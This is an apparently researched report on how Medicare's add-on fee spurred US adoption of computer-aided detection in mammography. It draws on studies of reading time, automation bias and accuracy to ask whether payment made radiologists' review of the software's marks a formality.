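# How payment shaped computer-aided detection in mammography, and what it teaches about human oversight of AI

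## How mammograms are read and what detection software adds

Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography is software that marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to judge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first such product in 1998. From 2001, Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, paid clinics extra for each mammogram they ran through CAD. American clinics used CAD on 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and on 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Large studies of everyday practice found no gain in accuracy. This history can help test the wider claim that commercial incentives turn human review of machine output into a formality.

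### Screening and its four possible results

Screening means examining women who have no symptoms to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. Americans have nearly 40 million mammograms a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The National Cancer Institute estimated in *Computer-Aided Interpretation of Mammograms* (2007) that about 70% of mammograms are for screening.

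A standard examination consists of four images, two of each breast. The radiologist looks mainly for masses and microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that show up as bright specks. Clusters of these specks are the main sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The radiologist either clears the woman until her next screen or recalls her for further tests.

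*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways radiologists miss cancers. Sometimes their eyes never settle on the spot, and sometimes they see it but judge it harmless. A mark on the image can draw attention to a spot they overlooked, but it helps much less when they have already seen the spot and dismissed it.

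Suppose 1,000 women attend, five of them have cancer, and the radiologist recalls 100.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4 (true positives) | 96 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not recalled | 1 (false negative) | 899 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged positive, is 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged negative, is 899 of 995, or about 90%. The recall rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, and the cancer detection rate is 4 per 1,000. Of the 100 women recalled, 96 do not have cancer.

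Actual American figures are close to these. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) report results for 2011 to 2018 in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*. On ordinary two-dimensional digital mammograms, radiologists recalled 10.3% of women, found 5.3 cancers per 1,000 screens and missed 0.8. On tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form now most common in the United States, they recalled 8.3%, found 5.8 and again missed 0.8. American radiologists fall short on false alarms more often than on missed cancers. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which cover 2011 to 2021, 94.3% of radiologists using tomosynthesis were within the range experts consider acceptable for sensitivity, but only 72.1% were within the range for specificity. Software that marks more suspicious spots therefore adds to the existing problem of false alarms.

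A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed is told her mammogram is clear. If a lump or another symptom leads to a diagnosis before her next screen is due, the cancer is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers are not always reading errors, because some tumours become visible only after the screen. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that reviewers who know the outcome can see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

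Reported sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow the women, so a figure quoted without its follow-up period means very little. Onega and colleagues counted cancers over 12 months. If researchers waited three years and four more of the 1,000 women turned out to have cancer, the radiologist's sensitivity would drop from 4 in 5 to 4 in 9, or 44%, even though the radiologist's readings had not changed. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, counted cancers in British women over 39 months, including those found at the next screen, and put the first human reader's sensitivity at 43.7%. Google's mammography program reached 54.1% on the same count. Its figure rose to 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found.

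Cancer is also so rare among screened women that we can learn almost nothing from small studies. Finding one more cancer in the example above would raise sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, estimate that 10,000 screens yield about 50 cancers, which is enough to measure the detection rate only to within ±1.4 per 1,000.

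### One radiologist or two

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The European standard is double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* explain.

A second radiologist finds a modest number of additional cancers but also causes more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screens, the first radiologist's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers and the second's to another 82, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. The second radiologist also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer. The gain of 0.8 per 1,000 is smaller than the margin of error in a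 study of 10,000 women, so testing whether software can match it requires a much larger study.

Discussion between readers removes many false alarms. Among the 22,673 women in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, at least one of two radiologists noticed something in 6.3% of cases, and the consensus conference recalled about half of those, or 3.1% of all the women. The programme found 5.07 cancers per 1,000, close to the American rate, with less than a third of the American recall rate for two-dimensional mammograms. The comparison is rough because populations and screening intervals differ. Britain, for example, screens every three years, while the US National Cancer Institute recommended in 2007 that women over 40 attend every one to two years.

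Some programmes hide the first reader's verdict from the second reader, and others do not. Second readers who cannot see it recall more women and find more cancers, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Detection software raises the same issue of whether the radiologist should form a view before seeing the software's marks.

### How the software finds and marks spots

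In early CAD systems, a scanner digitised the film, the program analysed the image, and the radiologist compared a marked copy on a screen with the original film. *Computer-aided diagnosis of breast microcalcifications based on dual-tree complex wavelet transform* describes the usual stages of such a program, which cleans up the image, picks out candidate regions, measures features of each one and classifies it. The developers choose which features these programs measure. Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, give size, brightness, texture, shape and sharpness of the margin as typical examples. The program scores each candidate and marks those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also puts more marks on healthy tissue.

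Gilbert and colleagues used version 5.0 of ImageChecker, from the American company R2 Technology. The software placed an asterisk over a possible mass, a triangle over possible calcifications and a four-pointed star over a spot with both, with larger symbols for higher scores. The researchers set the thresholds to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, with an expected 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per set of four films. In a random sample of 861 women without cancer, 64% had at least one mark. At that rate, about 640 of the 1,000 women in the example, five of whom would have cancer, would have a marked mammogram.

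Radiologists still did nearly all the work of telling real warnings from false ones. In one study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they rejected 97.4% of the marks. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for two months to dismiss marks, using practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%. CAD was better at finding calcifications than masses, but radiologists tend to spot calcifications unaided and overlook masses. Calcifications are also the main sign of DCIS, the least dangerous kind of breast cancer, so any extra cancers CAD found were likely to include many cases of it.

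The newer deep-learning programs, which this account calls AI reading software, learn directly from large numbers of images, so developers no longer have to specify the features. Their output also differs. MammoScreen, for example, marks findings and gives a suspicion score for each finding, each breast and the whole examination, according to its FDA clearance document, reproduced by Innolitics. A clinic can use the whole-examination score to rank cases, or count a score above some cut-off as a vote to recall, which marks alone do not allow.

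Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and one based on old data can be badly wrong. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program at two London screening services without affecting patients. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to reset the cut-off after about two weeks.

### Ways of dividing the work

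| Arrangement | What the software contributes | Human readings of each mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Second-reader use | Marks that appear after the radiologist's unaided judgement | One, plus a second look at marked spots |
| Concurrent use | Marks or scores visible from the start | One, or two under double reading |
| Sorting by risk | A score that determines how many radiologists read the case | None, one or two |
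| Replacing one of two readers | A verdict in place of one radiologist's | One, plus another if the verdicts differ |
| Reading alone | The only verdict | None |

The makers of early CAD intended it for second-reader use. Under the instructions for one product, given in the FDA's *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE*, the radiologist reviews each case in the conventional way, then re-examines the regions the software marked, and only then makes a final assessment. The software's output does not count as a separate assessment. People also call software a "second reader" when it replaces a radiologist in a European programme, but in that role its assessment counts towards the decision and one fewer person looks at the images.

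Schemes that sort mammograms by risk differ greatly in how much they leave to people. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, at least one person read every mammogram. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 7 without the software's marks, one radiologist read those scored 8 or 9 with the marks, and two radiologists read those scored 10 with the marks. The trial recalled the 1% of women with the highest risk by default, unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. Other schemes clear the lowest-scoring women with no human reading. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, most of them simulations on past screens, that group made up 20% to 70% of examinations.

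When software replaces one of two readers and disagrees with the other, another radiologist usually decides. A simpler version recalls the woman if either the person or the software flags her, without arbitration. Software can also supplement two human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram as before and a panel of senior readers reviewed the cases they had cleared but the software had flagged.

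Regulators treat these arrangements differently. The American rule on detection software, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, describes the software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The rule excludes sorting software, which belongs to a separate class according to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The Commission rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

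### The two parts of an American fee

The technical component of an American imaging fee pays for equipment, supplies and the staff who take the images, and the professional component pays the physician for interpreting them. When a hospital owns the machine, it collects the technical component, and the radiologist or the radiologist's group collects the professional one. A practice that owns its machines collects both.

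The National Cancer Institute reported that in 2005 Medicare paid $85.65 for a film screening mammogram and $135.29 for a digital one, plus about $20 if the clinic used CAD. Whoever receives that $20 has the reason to buy the software, but may not be the person whose attention it affects. The professional component, which pays for the radiologist's reading, is a flat sum per examination, so a radiologist earns the same for a mammogram whether reading it takes one minute or four.

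### What would count as less scrutiny

To judge whether payment reduced human scrutiny, this report uses the standard of substantive review, which means review by a person who has the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine and who catches a measurable share of its errors. Discussions of computer-aided detection (CAD) often treat three things as one, though each can occur without the others.

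A clinic may run the software, collect the fee, and find the same cancers as before. That wastes money and perhaps causes needless recalls, but the radiologist may be reading as attentively as ever.

Reading may also become faster. Throughput, the number of cases a reviewer finishes in a given time, is easy to measure but is a poor measure of care, because a radiologist can save time on steps that had no benefit. Accuracy can also change when reading time doesn't. In one experiment cited in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time hardly changed (146 seconds against 149).

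Less careful reading is harder to detect, and overall accuracy can hide it. If 50 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, a radiologist might find 40 of the cancers unaided. With the software, the radiologist might find three more because of its marks, but miss three that careful reading would have caught, having begun to skim wherever there is no mark. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of any, when it is wrong. The radiologist would still find 40 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%, the same as if they had read with full care and ignored every mark. Only a separate count of how many cancers the radiologist found among those the software failed to mark can distinguish the two cases.

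Even proof that radiologists read less carefully with the software would not show that money caused it, since they might rely on the software's marks regardless of payment. To attribute the change to payment, researchers would have to compare radiologists who use the same software under different fees.

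## Medicare's extra fee and the spread of detection software

American clinics could buy CAD from the summer of 1998, but Medicare paid nothing extra for it until April 2001. That year clinics used it on about 5% of older women's screening mammograms, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those that Medicare paid for. The fee is probably the main reason for the growth in the early years, although other changes at the time also favoured CAD.

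### The 1998 approval

The FDA approved R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, about six months after receiving the application, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. It approved the device for second-reader use on routine screening mammograms.

The evidence came from clinical studies by the manufacturer, R2, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA (1998) reported that radiologists using the software found almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. The agency estimated that radiologists simply overlook about 10 of the 20 cancers they miss, so a gain of eight was close to the most that the software's marks could achieve.

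Results like these did not carry over to ordinary clinics. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, note that the early studies supporting CAD were laboratory tests of how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. In ordinary screening, they estimate that CAD would at best find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

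### How Congress came to add a fee

FDA approval lets a company sell a device but does not require insurers to pay for it. Clinics also had little money to spend on mammography. *The economics of breast imaging* (Feig, 2005) cites a 2001 survey by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional association, in which a screening mammogram cost $105.57 on average to produce, excluding the radiologist's work. Medicare paid about $50 toward that cost. The ACR wanted Congress to raise the payment for all mammograms, while manufacturers wanted higher payments for new technology.

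In September 2000 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills that would have paid $155 for a digital screening mammogram, more than twice the rate for film. The chief executive of Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital mammography machine, told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that the backers included his company and GE Medical Systems, which already sold such a machine. GE would not confirm the claim. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a breast cancer charity, also supported the higher payment.

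The ACR opposed the provision in a letter to Congress. Its board chair, Harvey Neiman, wrote that the provision could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decided what was medically appropriate. The ACR objected to tying payment to a technology that nobody had independently shown to be better than film, and it wanted the money to benefit all women who needed mammograms. The letter was about digital mammography, but the objection applies equally to CAD, since the evidence for CAD's approval had come from the company selling it.

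Joshua Fenton and colleagues, who studied the spread of CAD in 2010, also described how manufacturers lobbied Congress for the CAD fee. According to a summary of their account in Health Imaging's *AIM*, manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early marketing. Members of Congress may have feared that voters would accuse them of denying women an advance in breast cancer screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to assess the medical evidence.

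The provision became section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000. Three congressional committees assembled the Act largely to raise Medicare payments to hospitals, nursing facilities and other providers, according to *Medicare Provisions in the Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection* (Chaikind, Tilson and colleagues, 2001). Section 104 set payment for digital mammograms at 150% of the rate for a diagnostic film mammogram, and added $15 for film that a clinic scanned and analysed with software. The radiology news site AuntMinnie pointed out at the time, in *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, that the FDA had approved only one such system for breast imaging, R2's. R2 was therefore the only company that could benefit from the $15 payment at first, although the section named no company.

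Congress wrote the $15 fee into law, and the radiologists' association had asked for something else. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, instead says that Medicare's administrators allowed higher payment for CAD to relieve a shortage of mammogram readers caused by low pay. The review is right that pay was low.

### What Medicare paid for

The rules for the first nine months are in the Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). This was the agency that ran Medicare, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. From 1 April 2001 a clinic billed code G0203 for a film screening mammogram that it had digitised and analysed. Medicare then paid the lowest of three amounts:

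- what the clinic actually charged
- the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts
- the $69.23 limit for a screening mammogram plus $15, or $84.23

AuntMinnie reported that the diagnostic rate averaged about $81 nationally. In an average area, the second amount was therefore the lowest, and the actual supplement was closer to $12 than $15. Of the full $15, 68% ($10.20) was for the technical component and 32% ($4.80) was for the professional component.

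The $15 applied only until the end of 2001, and the government then had to decide whether the new tests needed new codes, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary of the Act for the medical device industry. In 2002 Medicare replaced the combined code with an add-on code, which clinics billed alongside the ordinary mammogram.

| Period | Code for screening CAD | Medicare's extra payment |
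|---|---|---|
| April to December 2001 | G0203, covering the whole examination | Up to $15 |
| 2002 and 2003 | 76085, add-on | $17.74 in 2002, $19.13 from March 2003 |
| From 2004 | 76083, add-on | About $20 in 2005 |
| Later, until the end of 2016 | 77052, add-on | About $7 in 2015 |
| From 2017 | None | Nothing |

Diagnostic mammograms had parallel add-on codes from 2002, the last of which was 77051. The $19.13 fee consisted of $15.82 for the technical component and $3.31 for the professional one, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). (The article gives the 2002 total as $17.14, but its components add up to $17.74, which matches the 7.8% increase it reports.) The technical share had grown from 68% to 83%, and most of the money went to whoever owned the equipment.

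To collect the fee, a clinic had to run the software and also bill for the mammogram. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2004) required claims contractors to refuse the add-on code if a clinic billed it alone. The code's definition called for computer analysis "with further physician review for interpretation". It did not specify how long that review should take, or whether the radiologist should read the mammogram unaided first, as the FDA envisaged in its approval. The fee was $19.13 whatever the radiologist concluded, and whether they re-examined every marked spot or glanced at the marks and dismissed them all. Patients paid part of it through Medicare's usual coinsurance.

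The $3.31 was at least meant to pay for extra work, as Fenton explained in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010). The radiologist has to look at the film, look at the marks and then reconsider the film. Feig cites a study that timed the reading of a screening mammogram, including dictation and paperwork, at five minutes. Medicare's professional component for that reading was about $22 in 2001, and at that rate $3.31 pays for about 45 seconds.

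### Whether to buy

In 2003 Gerald Kolb, a consultant to breast clinics, calculated when a CAD system would pay for itself, and AuntMinnie published his figures in *Effective breast CAD still harbors a few workflow caveats*. Kolb assumed a purchase price of $225,000 for a machine that could digitise and display 96 mammograms in an eight-hour day. With maintenance, software upgrades and extra help from an aide, the annual cost came to $77,000. He counted only the technical fee as income, and put it at $15.57, slightly below the $15.82 announced that February.

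At a fee of $15.57 per mammogram, covering $77,000 a year takes about 4,950 mammograms, or 20 a day over 250 working days. Nearly all of each fee after that is surplus.

| Mammograms a day | CAD fees a year | Surplus after $77,000 in costs | Surplus per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $97,313 | $20,313 | $3.25 |
| 30 | $116,775 | $39,775 | $5.30 |
| 50 | $194,625 | $117,625 | $9.41 |
| 60 | $233,550 | $156,550 | $10.44 |
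| 80 | $311,400 | $234,400 | $11.72 |

(The published table gives the fees at 60 a day as $244,550, a misprint, since 15,000 mammograms at $15.57 come to $233,550.)

Kolb's figures assume that someone pays the Medicare rate for every examination. Private insurers did not always cover CAD in 2003, and the amount varied when they did. If a third of a clinic's patients were on Medicare and nobody paid for CAD for the rest, the clinic would need about 60 mammograms a day, instead of 20, to break even. A busy centre could still manage that, but a small practice couldn't. Some small practices paid larger centres a fee per examination to digitise and analyse their films.

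Fenton told Nafziger that a practice could recoup its upfront investment after about 5,000 mammograms and that the rest was "money in the bank". On Kolb's figures, it would take more than that. A clinic needed about 5,000 mammograms every year to cover its annual costs, and 5,000 fees of $19.13 come to about $96,000, less than half the $225,000 purchase price.

The calculation also leaves out the radiologist's time. Michael Ulissey, a radiologist in Texas whose centre used CAD and sold CAD processing to other practices, told AuntMinnie that checking the marks added 10 to 15 minutes a day. The centre had screened almost 13,000 women in a year for a study, or roughly 50 a day, which would be 12 to 18 seconds per mammogram. If his estimate is right, the professional fee more than covered the time. Other radiologists found checking much more burdensome, especially with film. R. James Brenner,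 who directed breast imaging at a centre in California, called CAD "just too laborious" without digital mammography.

Even at 80 mammograms a day, a surplus of $11.72 each would not have closed the gap of about $55 between the average cost of producing a mammogram and Medicare's payment in 2001. But CAD did reduce the loss on each mammogram, which gave clinics that were losing money a good reason to buy the machine and then run every mammogram through it, including those where the radiologist saw no need for help.

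Radiologists tended to use CAD on nearly all of their mammograms or on none. Of the 271 radiologists whom Lehman and colleagues studied between 2003 and 2009, 82 always used CAD and 82 never did. The other 107 used it on a median of 93% of their mammograms. Some of these 107 worked at one site that had CAD and another that did not, so their use depended on what each site had bought.

### How quickly use grew

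The usual adoption figures come from three studies that counted different things. Fenton and colleagues studied women aged 68 to 89, using Medicare records linked to cancer registries. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted claims nationwide under fee-for-service Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly for each service. Lehman and colleagues used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of regional mammography registries covering women of all ages.

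| Year | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Screening mammograms of Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89 that clinics ran through CAD |
| 2003 | 26.9% | The same |
| 2004 | 39% | Screening mammograms under fee-for-service Medicare for which clinics billed CAD |
| 2008 | 74% | The same |
| 2003 | 5% | Screening mammograms in the consortium that were digital and read with CAD |
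| 2012 | 83% | The same |

The two figures for 2003 differ because the consortium's 5% leaves out film mammograms read with CAD, and most CAD use that year was on film. The 5% and 83% are shares of all screening mammograms, although the first section of this report wrongly described them as shares of digital ones only. The rise from 5% to 83% therefore reflects both the spread of CAD and the replacement of film by digital machines, so it can't show how much difference the fee made. The Medicare figures are better for that purpose, but they have a smaller flaw because they record billing rather than use. Clinics had no billing code for CAD before April 2001, so the claims omit any use in the first three months of that year.

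The share of facilities using CAD is higher than the share of examinations using it, because a facility counts as a user even if it analyses only some of its mammograms with CAD. About 10% of American mammography facilities had adopted CAD within three years of its approval, and more than 90% had it by 2016.

### Payment and the other explanations

The timing suggests that the fee drove adoption. Few clinics bought CAD in the three years it was available without a Medicare payment, and then use among older women rose more than fivefold in two years. In July 2003 AuntMinnie reported an estimate by the market research firm Frost & Sullivan that American CAD revenue had more than doubled in 2002, to $65.2 million, nearly all of it from mammography. The firm's analyst called the economic benefit the biggest incentive to buy and the clinical benefit secondary. Independent imaging clinics were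 buying CAD much faster than other facilities, which the firm attributed directly to the improved economics. In 2008 private offices still used CAD more than hospitals did, on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms compared with 70%, though the gap had narrowed.

But new products often start slowly, and some clinics bought CAD before any fee existed. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001) reports that R2 had about 200 systems at 150 American sites by June 2001, only two months after payments began. Some of these buyers may have acted once Congress had passed the Act, expecting the fee. AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market* reports that R2 had sold only ten systems in Europe at around the same time, mostly to research sites. The fee may not explain the whole difference, because R2 had concentrated its marketing on the United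 States, and European programmes already had a second radiologist reading each mammogram.

The fee's effect on CAD purchases is hard to separate from the effect of new evidence. In September 2001, five months after payments began, Ulissey and colleagues published their study of almost 13,000 women, which reported that CAD increased cancer detection by 20%. A radiologist who read it and bought a system in 2002 might have done so without the fee, if the clinic could have afforded one.

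Fear of lawsuits was another motive. Missed breast cancers were the most common cause of malpractice suits in the United States, with judgments averaging $300,000. The chairman of The Doctors' Company, a national malpractice insurer, wrote in June 2001 that the prospect of fewer such suits was an "added incentive" to evaluate the system. R2 said it kept this argument out of its marketing. Ulissey told AuntMinnie that the extra time spent on CAD was lowering the risk of being sued. But radiologists had faced the same risk since 1998, so it cannot by itself explain why use rose sharply after 2001. It probably mattered more as CAD became common and radiologists without it began to look careless.

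Marketing and publicity had a similar effect. Television programmes featured CAD, and Frost & Sullivan's analyst thought having it helped clinics attract patients. That advantage would also have existed without the fee, though the fee let manufacturers promise clinics a return on their money as well.

The change to digital equipment matters more for the later years. With film, staff had to feed each examination through a scanner, which took about five minutes at Ulissey's centre. Digital machines removed that step, which made CAD cheaper to run. Manufacturers also sold the two together. In 2010 the marketing director of Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, told Nafziger that buyers ordered CAD with more than 90% of the company's diagnostic workstations. But digital equipment can't explain the first surge, because Medicare did not pay for CAD on digital screening mammograms until April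 2003, and nearly all the growth that Fenton and colleagues measured was on film. Medicare also had a part in the change to digital, since section 104 had raised the payment for digital mammograms too.

By 2015 Medicare's payment for CAD had fallen to about $7, yet using the software had become routine. The size of the fee evidently mattered less once clinics had bought digital machines that included it.

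People in the field disagreed about how much money had influenced them. Carol Lee, who chaired the ACR's breast imaging commission, told Nafziger that it was hard to imagine any practice adopting a technology solely to make extra money, and compared CAD to a spell-checker. Hologic's marketing director believed the clinical evidence for CAD was overwhelming, but he or she was not surprised "that reimbursement drives behavior". They could both be right, because many radiologists sincerely expected CAD to help them find cancers, and the fee allowed clinics that were losing money on mammography to act on that belief. No study compared similar clinics with and without the fee, so nobody can say how much of the growth it caused. It probably accounts for most of the speed of adoption up to about 2004, and a shrinking share after that.

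### The $400 million estimate

By 2015 CAD cost more than $400 million a year, according to Lehman and colleagues, who found that it did not improve accuracy. They started from the FDA's estimate of 38.8 million mammograms a year. In the consortium's data, 80% of mammograms were for screening, and 83% of those were digital and read with CAD, which gives about 25.8 million examinations a year. Medicare paid roughly $7 for CAD on each one, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

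Lehman and colleagues do not say what share of the 25.8 million they assumed Medicare paid for. If Medicare had paid for all of them, the total would be $180 million. If private insurers had paid $20 for each, it would be $515 million. A total of $400 million is consistent with Medicare paying for about one-third. Although Congress created the fee for Medicare, private insurers would then have paid most of the cost, around $340 million compared with around $60 million for Medicare.

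The estimate is rough because it applies the consortium's percentages to the whole country. It also assumes that an insurer paid separately for every examination, which would make it too high. It leaves out diagnostic mammograms, and clinics used CAD on half of those covered by Medicare in 2008. But the trend is clear enough. Fenton and colleagues put Medicare's own spending on screening CAD at $19.5 million in 2003.

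### The end of the separate fee

When Lehman and colleagues published their results in September 2015, Fenton argued in an accompanying editorial that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve*, 2015). Separate payment ended soon afterwards. A change of code numbers has led some sources to date this to 2017 and others to 2018.

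According to Aubry and Verhovshek (2017), in *Billing and Coding*, the American Medical Association deleted its CAD add-on codes for 2017 and replaced them with mammography codes that cover the examination "including CAD when performed". Most private insurers use the Association's codes, but Medicare's computers could not yet process the new ones. For 2017, Medicare therefore told clinics to keep using its own screening code, G0202, which had the same wording. It planned to adopt the Association's numbers in 2018. Payment for CAD was therefore part of the mammogram fee by January 2017, and the 2018 change affected only the code numbers.

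Aubry and Verhovshek also say that Medicare's codes already included CAD in 2015 and 2016. That is hard to reconcile with Lehman and colleagues' report in 2015 that Medicare was paying $7 for CAD, or with Fenton's call that September for Medicare to stop paying. The separate payment ended by the start of 2017 at the latest, and probably at that time.

Under bundled payment, a clinic bills the same code whether or not it runs the software, so Medicare claims, the source of the adoption figures for 2001 to 2008, cannot show whether use fell after the fee ended. Clinics that already had CAD on digital machines had little to gain by switching it off, since they had already paid most of the cost. Clinics deciding whether to buy new software no longer had the fee to offset the price, so vendors had to offer some other benefit, mainly faster reading.

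## What the software's marks did to reading time and attention

Checking early CAD's marks added about 20 seconds to an American radiologist's reading, and each extra mark added more time. The effect on attention is harder to establish. In several experiments, people using CAD missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than people reading without it, most likely because they took the missing mark as reassurance. There is less evidence that they searched the images less carefully.

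### The intended order of reading

Besides judging each mammogram before they saw the marks, radiologists had to keep any finding of their own that CAD had not marked, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Under these rules CAD could prompt a radiologist to add a recall but not to cancel one, so in theory it could not cause a radiologist to miss a cancer. R2 claimed on ImageChecker's label that radiologists who used the device as labelled would run no greater risk of missing a lesion than in ordinary screening, as quoted in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013).

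*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that some British readers broke the rules for using CAD. Observers spent about a month with the readers, in a trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. The readers, who in Britain include specially trained radiographers as well as radiologists, were supposed to use a mark only as a cue to look at a spot, then judge the spot for themselves. One reader, looking at dense breast tissue, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and decided to recall the woman. Others treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall. Readers also learned what CAD tended to mark, and sometimes dismissed a mark because they had expected it.

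A radiologist could follow the order exactly, reading the mammogram before seeing CAD's marks, and still be influenced by them. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who is unsure about a shadow, and knows that the marks are coming, might provisionally clear the woman and wait to see whether CAD marks it. If CAD doesn't, the woman stays cleared. The radiologist hasn't changed a recall to a clearance, but might have recalled her without CAD.

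How often American radiologists kept to the order is largely unknown. Medicare claims are no help, because the billing code did not require it.

### How long the marks took

Checking CAD's marks slowed radiologists down in a British study, although R2's developers had suggested it would not. Khoo and colleagues tested CAD in Britain's screening programme in 2005, on film mammograms from 6,111 women. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) reports that a reading took 25 seconds without CAD and 45 seconds with it. *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley) reports that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, while adding a second reader raised it by 8.2%. A second reading therefore added only about five seconds more than checking the marks did, and raised sensitivity roughly six times as much.

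Tchou and colleagues timed five radiologists as they read 267 digital screening mammograms for *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (2010). The radiologists took an average of 118 seconds to reach a decision without CAD and another 23 seconds to review the marks, an increase of 19%. Each marked cluster of calcifications added 3.2 seconds and each marked mass 7.3 seconds. The marks led to additional findings in five cases, made the radiologists more confident in 38 and less confident in 21. In at least 203 of the 267 cases, reviewing the marks changed neither the findings nor the radiologist's confidence. The reviews took about 102 minutes in total, or about 20 minutes for each case with additional findings, which were not necessarily cancers.

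An observer sat beside the radiologists in that study, which may have made them more conscientious than usual. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of routine work from 2011 to 2014. They measured reading time as the time between one signed report and the next, and counted the marks on each mammogram. The sample was 1,832 mammograms read by ten radiologists, with a median of two marks per mammogram. Schwartz and colleagues expected radiologists to ignore the marks when there were many, because they had the impression that they did so themselves. Joshua Fenton had also suggested that experienced radiologists might ignore marks.

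The records showed that reading time rose with the number of marks, contrary to the claim that radiologists ignored the marks. In the model that Schwartz and colleagues fitted, each mark adds 0.0426 to the natural logarithm of the reading time, an increase of 4.35% per mark (95% confidence interval 2.80% to 5.92%). A reading that takes 120 seconds with no marks would take about 125 seconds with one mark and 131 with two. An earlier analysis of the same data had seemed to confirm that radiologists ignored the marks, but it tested each radiologist separately and so had too little data in each test to detect the effect.

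The study cannot show that radiologists spent the extra time on the marks, because images that are hard to interpret may attract more marks and also take longer to read. The model adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion, which should remove part of this problem. The estimate of about five seconds per mark also falls between the two figures that Tchou and colleagues obtained by direct timing.

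Schwartz and colleagues used only weekend readings, when radiologists worked alone and could go home as soon as they had finished. Even with this reason to hurry, the radiologists took longer over mammograms with more marks. Medicare's flat fee paid them nothing extra for the time.

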